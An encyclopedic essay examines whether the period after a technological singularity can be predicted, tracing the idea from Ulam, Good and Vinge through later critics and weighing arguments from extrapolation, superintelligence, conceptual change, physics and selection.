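# Whether the period after a technological singularity can be imagined or predicted from the present

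## Where the claim comes from and what it says

A technological singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, together with the rapid change that many writers expect to follow. The idea usually comes with the claim that people living before such an event cannot know what happens after it. The best-known version of this claim is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction novelist, who described the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". If the claim holds without qualification, no forecast, plan or novel set after the event has any basis.

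### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero.

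The wording is Ulam's, from his summary of a conversation. It describes an end to human affairs as we know them, and doesn't mention machine minds or whether the future can be foreseen. Someone could agree that human affairs as we know them will stop and still expect to know a good deal about what replaces them. Von Neumann was a keen forecaster. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the new calamity he expected soon afterwards never came.

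The statistician Irving John Good (1966) brought machine minds into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. (Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence" for any mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work.) Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough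 to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper's opening sentence says that human survival depends on building one early, which suggests that Good did not consider the aftermath unknowable.

Vinge made the loss of foresight central to his account of the singularity, first in a January 1983 opinion column for the magazine *Omni*. He lists the column in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he set out the idea at length for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

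In the 1993 paper, Vinge quotes both predecessors. He thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, and that Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". For Vinge, the arrival of superhuman minds was the essence of the singularity, and without them the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He named four routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also drew a distinction, on which much of the later debate depends, between weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and strong superhumanity, a more capable kind of mind. He thought that most speculation had dealt only with the weak sort.

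The 1993 paper does not mention black holes, though later accounts often credit it with comparing the singularity to one. For example, the press text in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* says Vinge compared the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The paper also does not mention the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which no signal returns; other people applied that term to his view.

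The equations of general relativity break down at the centre of a black hole, so nobody can use them to calculate what happens there. They still work at the horizon, so a physicist can compute what happens to an object that falls through, although no information about it will ever come back. Applied to history, the centre means that our models fail, while the horizon means that we can't get information about a period in which our models may still hold. Vinge's talk of discarding models fits the centre, the image he used in 1983.

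### Taking the word apart

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to give the idea a proper hearing. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks anyone could join the debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author on different occasions. He found three separate ideas in the term. Verticality is change so fast that the curve of progress becomes almost vertical. Superintelligence is the arrival of minds far beyond ours. Unpredictability is the claim that we cannot know what will follow. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came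 true and people had foreseen the result fairly well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its unpredictability. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand each other.

The writer Damien Broderick, another of the thirteen, reported a different, three-part division by Anders Sandberg, who wrote on transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits. Sandberg's "transcension" is the change of people into something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or by moving minds into computers. His "inflection point" is the moment when progress, pictured as an S-shaped curve, is fastest and begins to slow. His "prediction horizon" is the date after which much of what happens is too strange for us to predict or understand.

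An inflection point depends only on the course of progress and would exist even if everybody had foreseen it. A prediction horizon, the time beyond which a given observer's forecasts do no better than uninformed guesses, also depends on the observer and may be more distant for a better-informed one. Sandberg thought transcension the most dangerous of his senses of "singularity" because so many discussions of it end with "we cannot predict anything", much as a believer may end an explanation with the will of God.

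In a 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision-making, grouped people who discuss the singularity into three schools. He described each as having a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past misleads us about how much change to expect | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
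| Event Horizon | Minds better than human will bring a future different in kind, far weirder than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

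The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long trend towards denser computer chips, past the first smarter-than-human machine. This forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also assumes that progress continues at the old pace, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other, because the claim that machines will reach superintelligence before they hit physical limits is a prediction about the time after the first superhuman mind. A writer therefore cannot consistently apply both Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's unknowability to the decades after the singularity.

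### Definition or thesis?

In *Re: Black Goo*, an exchange on the Extropians' list, one participant, citing Vinge, used "Singularity" for "the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless". Another replied that this definition has the odd consequence that a singularity exists only relative to an observer at a given moment. Anyone who found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence would face no singularity, even in the middle of explosive growth in computing power. The second participant proposed using "singularity" for the explosive change, whether or not anyone can foresee its result, and "the horizon" for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless.

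The proposal is sound. If unpredictability is part of the definition, then "the singularity is unpredictable" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and carries no information about superhuman minds. It remains an open question whether any event will fit the description. Proof that engineers will soon build a superintelligence would not settle this, since some forecasts might still hold after it arrived. Writers confuse the issue when they show that superhuman machines are likely, call their arrival "the singularity", and then infer from the name that it is unpredictable. Yudkowsky had a related complaint about an old Extropian FAQ, which defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. He wrote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that an idea needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition" to count as a thesis.

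The unknowability claim rests on roughly the following three premises. First, minds more capable than ours will decide most of what happens once they exist. Second, nobody can foresee what happens without foreseeing what those minds will do. Third, a less capable mind cannot foresee what a more capable one will do. *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, supports the third premise by arguing that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be one. Each premise could be false while the others are true.

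Vinge uses the term inconsistently. In the 1993 paper he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and some pages later he says the same of the "intellectual runaway". Neither is the same as unpredictability. Yet in a remark included in Elon University's profile of him, he says the reason for the name is that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". A reason for choosing a name is not quite a definition, but many readers took it for one. Bostrom thought this unfortunate because it tended to create "a mental block". If unpredictability is left out of the definition, the word refers to an event, and evidence can count for or against the claim that nobody can foresee what follows.

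### Predicting, imagining and understanding

The word "know" is also ambiguous, since it can mean to predict, to imagine or to understand. To predict is to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. To imagine is to form a concrete picture of a possible situation. To understand is to grasp why something is so once somebody explains it.

A person can predict, imagine or understand an event without doing the other two. A woman with an old car predicts that it won't start on freezing mornings because it has failed on most of them for three winters, but she doesn't know why and has no picture of what happens under the bonnet. She can imagine in detail the steering wheel coming off in her hands on the motorway, though she doesn't expect this to happen and couldn't explain it if it did. When the engine dies one mild afternoon, for a reason she had neither predicted nor imagined, she understands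 it once the mechanic tells her that a corroded wire lost contact.

Even if a novelist cannot picture life among superhuman minds, someone may still be able to assign probabilities to what it would be like. And even if people fail to predict what such minds do, they may still be able to follow an explanation afterwards.

Forecasts also differ in what they are about:

- Dates. Good expected his machine before 2001, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Both men were dating the arrival, which a person can do while holding that everything afterwards is unknowable.
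- Detailed events, such as what a particular machine will do on a particular day. Yudkowsky's illustration of the strong Event Horizon claim is of this sort: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you must play at its level.
- Broad outcomes: whether humans survive, or whether power ends up with one agent or with many.
- Outer limits, meaning what no mind could do however capable it was. A forecast that nothing will travel faster than light picks out no event. It only rules some out.
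- What life would feel like. Vinge wrote of minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and found the prospect "essentially strange and different". This is a matter for imagination far more than for probability.

In its strong form, the unknowability claim is that nobody can know anything beforehand about any item on this list for the time after the singularity. Bostrom stressed how strong this claim is, since it means that we lack the knowledge and also that no one could obtain it. A single well-founded forecast on any of these subjects would refute it. Vinge did not keep to the strong form, "completely unknowable", in 1993. He wrote that he had "only analogies" for what happens a month or two after the event, but then he made guesses. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at rates far above speech or writing, and he expected niches to remain for programs of merely human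 ability inside larger minds. He even said that the best guesses would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which is incompatible with the strong form because it implies that some guesses about the period are better than others.

The weak form holds that people can know much less about what follows a singularity than earlier people could know about the changes ahead of them. Earlier people may not have known much either. The SF Encyclopedia records the suggestion that past versions of our culture could not have predicted our own internet-linked existence. If that is right, a defender of the weak form has to show that superhuman minds would make the future even less predictable than it already is. The LessWrong entry states a stronger version, in which the future is unpredictable in a way "qualitatively different" from the results of other technological advances. Someone might accept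 the weak form for forecasts of detailed events and the feel of daily life, doubt it for broad outcomes, and reject it for outer limits.

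## The case that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be known

Vinge's writings contain five separate arguments that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be known, though he never listed them as such. Other writers have since made some of them more exact. The arguments differ in how much they would prove. People might still be able to predict whether humans survive even if nobody can predict a superhuman mind's next action, but nearly every forecast would fail if our basic concepts stopped applying.

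### Extrapolation breaks down

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account of trying to write a story that extended technology in a straight line until it produced a mind greater than human. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that the arrival of such minds is "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The 1993 paper adds that other science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

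The argument is that we form expectations by extending patterns from the past, and all of those patterns come from a time when no mind was greater than a human's. Once greater minds drive events, the patterns would stop holding, so we could learn nothing by extending them past that point.

World population offers a real case of a model that ran into a mathematical singularity. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published it in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave the date on which the number of people would become infinite as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the growth law, which they fitted to 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958:

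dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Here N is the number of people, t is time in years, and a and k are constants. If k were 0, population would grow by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The best fit put k at about 1, so the percentage itself rises in proportion to the number of people. With k at exactly 1, the solution is

N = C/(T − t)

where T is the date in November 2026 and C is another constant. This is the function 1/x again, with the time remaining in place of x. Each time the remaining time halves, the population doubles, and as it runs out the population goes to infinity. (Some press accounts, such as The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026), describe the growth as exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity on any date.)

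The curve predicted world population well for about thirty years. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. MacEachern says the population began to lag behind the curve in about 1993, while Willms still has it ahead in 1994. In 1993, the world had roughly 5.6 billion people and 33 years remained before the predicted date, which makes C about 185 billion. With that value, the simplified formula gives 18.5 billion people for November 2016 and 185 billion for November 2025. The actual population today is about 8.3 billion.

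Von Foerster's population equation could never have held until its doomsday date. With two years left, it requires the population to double within a year, so every woman, whatever her age, would have to bear two children that year. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. The date was also uncertain. The modelling tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

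So the model broke down, as a model with a singularity must. Birth rates fell instead. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. People could understand this change after it happened, and to some extent beforehand, since the 1960 paper had argued that lower birth rates could prevent the crush. The failure of one model therefore doesn't show that all others will fail.

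A defender of Vinge can answer that ordinary people caused the fall in birth rates, and other people could study them, whereas minds beyond ours will cause whatever follows the singularity. If so, the case rests on the claim that we can't understand or predict such minds, and the breakdown of old trends adds little to it. Vinge's own explanation of the metaphor is milder than his conclusion. In his 1998 reply to the commentators Hanson had gathered, he explained a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", which implies that a description is still possible.

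### Why true blow-up is hard to reach

The same kind of equation appears in models of an intelligence explosion, with the capability of AI systems, A, in place of population. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines when such a model produces a singularity, meaning an infinite value at a finite date. Many economists' models make A increase at a rate proportional to A^r. Any r above 1 then gives a singularity, so growth faster than exponential always ends in one, but this is a result of the chosen formula. If A instead increases at the rate A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

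A further obstacle is that improvement happens in rounds. Each AI system helps to build its successor, and each round takes some time, which the paper calls the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date and capability grows past every limit over those rounds. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years.

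The rounds can shrink towards zero length without producing a singularity. If they take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, their total length grows without limit. If every round takes at least some fixed time, such as a day for running tests, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability stays finite no matter how large each improvement is. The paper concludes that the default case is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. The same reasoning rules out the 1960 equation, because a human generation takes a couple of decades however many people there are.

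These points remove the mathematical support that the word "singularity" seems to give Vinge. A very steep curve has a definite value at every point, and the mathematics does not identify a date after which forecasting must fail. This does not refute Vinge, who never claimed that anything would become infinite. More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, quotes him as saying that his use of the word "is not meant to imply that some variable blows up to infinity".

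### A mind that could predict it would be its equal

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's intuition about greater minds into a formal claim. Nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof, which works by contradiction:

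1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

The third step holds only if the predictions cover all, or nearly all, of the system's decisions. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen, but this does not make her a grandmaster. The conclusion includes this requirement in the words "precisely and consistently", which makes the proof hard to fault but also means it proves less than it seems to.

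The second and third steps also assume that the person predicts without tools. Suppose she has an exact copy of the program and its inputs, and runs the copy an hour before the original. If the program is deterministic, she can learn every decision in advance without becoming more intelligent. She could not do this with pencil and paper, because she would finish centuries after the program had made its decisions. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the copy did the predicting, but then how much people can foresee depends on their tools as well as their intelligence.

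The proof also does not support the strong form of the unknowability claim. According to *On Controllability of AI*, unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". Someone could accept the proof and still give a 90 per cent probability to some outcome, or be confident of the result a system will reach without knowing the steps it will take. The proof does not depend on a singularity either. Since the 1990s, people have been able to predict that a chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves, and they have been in the same position with people cleverer than themselves for much longer.

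### We would be to them as animals are to us

A chess player who can't guess the next move still knows what a move is and what it is for. A dog watching its owner fill in a tax return understands less than that, because it doesn't know that taxes exist.

Vinge wrote in the 1993 paper that the change would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He also thought that superhuman machines would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. These comparisons suggest that people could no more understand that future than a dog can understand human affairs.

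Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity supports the comparison. He illustrated the weak kind with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. For every day that passes for them, he has about 2,700 years to work out how to persuade them to release him. His plan would surprise them, but because he has a human mind, they could follow each step given enough time. To illustrate the strong kind, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He expected the answer to be no. The dog would have more dog thoughts but would come no closer to understanding what humans understand.

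The argument relies on an analogy with dogs. The kind of mind a dog has keeps it from understanding people, and more time would not help. Strongly superhuman minds would differ from ours as ours differ from a dog's, so we would not understand them however long we had, and could not foresee a world they had made.

The thought experiment supports the first premise well but gives no support to the second, because a large step between dogs and people doesn't show that there is another such step above people. The step from dog to human may have been of a special kind, after which a mind can at least follow explanations. Vinge reports Hanson's version of this alternative, that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and admits that he has no "killer argument" against it.

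Vinge also conceded in 1993 that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first. This matters because two of his four routes to the singularity involve improving people. In an exchange on the Extropians' mailing list with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the event more as a horizon, and that such people "might take it in stride". The future would remain unknowable to people who stayed as they were. Vinge thought that copying a human brain into a computer and running it faster would not be enough to change this, because the copied people would look superhuman from outside but would not be much greater within themselves.

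### Change comes too fast to follow

Vinge based his expectation of rapid change on a comparison of how fast natural selection, people and machines solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, so each trial takes a lifetime. People can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

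The argument from speed also assumes that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much will change, rather than on how many years will pass. Suppose a town planner can make useful forecasts of traffic and housing for the next ten years, but no further. If progress runs ten times faster, ten years' worth of change arrives in one year, so she can forecast only one year ahead. If it runs a hundred times faster, she can forecast about five weeks ahead, and at a thousand times, less than four days. These last two figures roughly fit the "month or two (or a day or two)" after which Vinge had only analogies to offer.

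The example shows why a faster world would be harder to plan for, but not that people would know nothing about it. The planner still foresees the same amount of change as before, but has less time to act on it. Her horizon would reach zero only if progress became infinitely fast, which the generation-time result makes unlikely. Some things, such as the growth of an oak or the Moon's orbit around the Earth, would also keep their current pace if nobody interfered with them.

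Vinge's position is nevertheless unusual in how quickly he expected the change to happen. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, pointed out that most thoughtful people would accept a slow version. If our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, superhuman minds may well appear, and we can hardly picture what they and their world will become. Vinge expected the same transformation within a few years of the first such minds. Hanson asked for an argument for that timing, since the analogy with evolution seemed to assume that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that much faster computers had so far made little difference to the rate of progress.

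### The concepts stop applying

A forecast has to use concepts, and Vinge thought some of the most important ones would fail. People normally assume that each mind is separate from others and stays the same individual from birth to death. In the 1993 paper, Vinge asked what happens to this idea "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. He thought the ideas of good and evil would fail too, because they depend on "isolated, immutable minds" that can exchange only a little information through speech and writing.

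Suppose a woman borrows money on Monday and promises to repay it on Friday. On Tuesday she divides into three, and on Wednesday two of them merge with a neighbour. If a forecaster said on Monday that she would keep her promise, that forecast is now hard to call right or wrong, because it is unclear who owes the money and whether one person or several would have to pay for the forecast to come true. Much of what we want to know about the future, such as how many people there will be and whether they will be free, raises the same difficulty.

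One argument for this view has three premises. The first is that our forecasts about people and societies use the concept of a separate, lasting self, or other concepts that depend on it. The second is that this concept applies only where minds are separate and lasting. The third is that after a singularity, minds will merge, copy themselves and change size. If all three are true, our forecasts on these subjects will be neither right nor wrong, because the questions they answer will no longer make sense.

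Vinge thought that even living forever would raise the problem. After a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To avoid this it would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the one it had started as. In the mailing-list exchange with Finney and colleagues, he compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. It seems strange to describe that growth as merely enhancing the embryo.

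Saying that our present concepts will fail is very different from saying that we could never learn the ones that replace them. Hanson's *Incomprehensible Minds* attributes the second claim to his opponents. On that view, studying the many possible kinds of mind would be futile because the important concepts "just cannot be understood by minds like ours". Vinge's examples support only the first claim. He even proposed a replacement for our present way of distinguishing oneself from others. It would depend on how much information passes between minds, so two minds with a fast enough connection would count as one.

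Vinge developed this picture in a short essay for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, which he attached to his 1998 reply. Bacteria pass genes to one another so freely that their species have hardly any boundaries, and companies merge and split while much of their knowledge survives. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of minds that would combine to solve a hard problem and then split into smaller ones, some only human-sized. Readers can understand this description even if they can't imagine being part of such a network. The argument also doesn't affect forecasts that don't mention selves. "The machines will use more electricity than Europe does now" would be true or false however many minds the machines contained.

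### Does the claim undermine itself?

If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, Vinge had no basis for calling the merging and copying of minds "essential features" of strong superhumanity. In the 1996 essay, he wrote that the period is in a sense beyond human knowing, but then spent a paragraph describing it. This inconsistency is more serious because he also uses the features as evidence. He argues that our concepts fail because minds will merge, which is itself a claim about what will happen after the singularity.

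The natural reply is that people can know the limits of their own knowledge. If a man who can't read Hungarian is told that a letter is in Hungarian, he can know before opening it that he won't understand it. He doesn't need to know anything about what it says.

This reply helps some of the arguments more than others. It works for Yampolskiy's proof, which uses only the definition of a superintelligence, and for the argument from extrapolation, as long as that argument claims only that the old trends will lose their support. It works less well for the comparison with animals, which assumes that the new minds will be as far above us as we are above dogs. We would have to know quite a lot about those minds to be sure of that. The reply helps the argument from concepts least. If we know that minds will merge and copy themselves, we know something important about the period, and the strong form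 of the unknowability claim is false. Without that knowledge, we can't be sure that our concepts will fail.

Vinge could take the second option and treat his descriptions as conjecture, which is close to what he did. In the 1998 reply he called them scenarios and said they were not even consistent with one another. He told the mailing list that he liked to speculate about the period, usually after admitting that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". The argument from concepts then becomes the more modest one that minds may merge, so our concepts may fail, and we should not be confident in forecasts that depend on them. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the future is completely unknowable.

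### Vinge's answer to his critics in 1998

Several of the thirteen commentators attacked the unknowability claim, and Vinge noticed that this had become the most frequent criticism. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. Vinge reduced his claim to a "mild form", which he still thought very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

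He wrote that his intuition still supported the strong form, but he presented this only as an intuition. He noted that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, especially analogies with networks of computers. He added that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" of such minds increasingly plausible.

Vinge's doubts came from considering how much of a superhuman mind would be conscious. In people, self-awareness is probably a small part of what the brain does, and we rely on the rest for many things, including creativity. Vinge thought a superhuman mind might have the same structure on a larger scale. An enormous number of unconscious processes would sort and combine information, and a self-aware part, perhaps not much deeper than a human being, would use the results to make decisions. Such a creature would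 be "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'", and Vinge found it "fairly imaginable".

This possibility weakens the comparison with animals more than it weakens Yampolskiy's proof. People might be able to talk to the part at the top and understand its wishes, which dogs can't do with us. They still couldn't predict its decisions exactly, because those would depend on the vast unconscious part, which even the creature might be unable to explain.

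Hanson wrote that the reply had mostly convinced him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though "for some reason" Vinge still liked to use the word. Nine days later, Hanson complained that this milder description was hard to discuss, because by "singularity" Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Vinge replied that he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon", because "horizon" sounded to him like past technological changes, which the flexible human mind had been able to absorb. He thought this change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or perhaps a goldfish and a human. Brand reports in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, his summary of a later talk, that Vinge still thought the most likely outcome was a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable".

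## The case that physics, economics and competition still allow predictions

Physics, mathematics, economics and natural selection may impose constraints on any mind, however capable. If they do, people today can rule out some futures and expect others without knowing what superhuman minds will think. Several commentators in the 1998 debate, including Bostrom, Hanson and the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, took this position against Vinge. Sandberg later helped work out one of the resulting predictions in detail. Some of the constraints are much more secure than others.

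### What no mind can do

Nielsen pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Nobody knew before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence showed he had a very high chance. Forecasts about a world dominated by machines could be much less reliable than that and still be useful. Nielsen thought people could at least exclude some possibilities.

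One of Nielsen's examples was the speed of light. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. There is no evidence that signals can travel into the past, and there are theoretical reasons to reject the idea, so even a superintelligence very probably couldn't send signals faster than light. Nielsen also cited the no-cloning theorem, which says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, such as the exact condition of a single atom. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without new physics or knowing what the technology will be.

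Mathematics sets limits too. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to compute the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no program, including those nobody has thought of yet, can solve this problem efficiently on a conventional computer.

Greater computing power helps little with problems whose number of steps grows exponentially with their size. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2^n steps. A machine that performs 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second, about the most that one kilogram of matter could do, can solve the problem in one second for n up to 168. In a million seconds, it can solve it only for n up to 188.

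### Two limits on computing

A computer's speed depends on its energy, so physics also limits how much thinking a given amount of matter or sunlight can support. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains two such limits.

The earlier one, due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, concerns lost information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of the three other pairs went in. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Landauer showed that losing one bit costs at least

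E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so its whole output would pay for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

That figure depends on the computer's temperature and on the operations it uses. At 3 K, the same sunlight would power a hundred times as many erasures. Operations that lose no information, such as turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, need not release any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do every calculation using only these reversible operations.

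Lloyd's limit also applies to reversible operations. To perform an operation, a physical system has to change from one state to a distinguishable one. Quantum mechanics implies that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter has an energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

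A one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would perform about 4,000 times as many operations per second as the number of erasures the Sun's light could power at 300 K. The two limits don't conflict, since Lloyd counts all operations and Landauer's principle applies only to those that lose information. But such a machine would have to use all the energy in its mass for computing, and Lloyd warned that there is no guarantee anyone will reach the limit.

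### Expansion into space

In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions "at a substantial fraction of the speed of light".

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to spread to other galaxies using only techniques that known physics allows. In their scenario, a civilisation dismantles Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the job takes about 31 years. The swarm then launches probes that can copy themselves from local materials on arrival. The part that does the copying weighs 30 grams, but a probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light needs so much fusion fuel to slow down that it weighs about 15 tonnes at launch.

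The six hours in the title come from the following calculation:

1. A 15-tonne probe at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 9 × 10^20 joules.
2. It could reach any of about 762 million galaxies. Two probes for each galaxy makes 1.52 billion probes, with a total energy of 1.37 × 10^30 joules.
3. The launcher wastes half the energy supplied to it, so the civilisation needs 2.74 × 10^30 joules.
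4. The collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power, which is about 1.27 × 10^26 joules a second. At that rate the launch takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

If the copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launch would take about 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as many large dust grains, the probes would have difficulty getting beyond our small group of galaxies.

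This shows that colonisation is possible, but not that anyone would attempt it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that somebody probably would, because it would take so few resources that a small group could do it. Some groups might want to settle other galaxies, and others might want to escape their rulers, who might then send probes first to stop them. Space would stay empty only if every group capable of launching probes refrained or was prevented. The prediction therefore doesn't require knowing what any particular mind wants.

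By the same reasoning, probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than two and a half million galaxies, but we see no sign of any. This is some evidence against the argument that somebody would want to expand, although civilisations able to launch such probes may be extremely rare, or the probes may be hidden.

### Competition and selection

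In a mailing-list debate with colleagues, Finney used insects to show that a simple creature can predict some behaviour of a far more complex one. A butterfly knows nothing about human life, but it escapes many of the people who try to catch it because it avoids large animals. He suggested that people might likewise predict some simple facts about posthuman minds, perhaps including those that follow from selection.

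If many minds copy themselves with small differences and compete for the same resources, selection will favour the ones that spread best, whatever else they care about. Hanson used this reasoning to predict that a species moving from star to star would come to expand as fast as possible, leaving no resources for later use. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this requires many generations of colonies. If probes fly straight to distant galaxies, there may be only two steps between the home world and its furthest colony, which gives selection little time to change anything.

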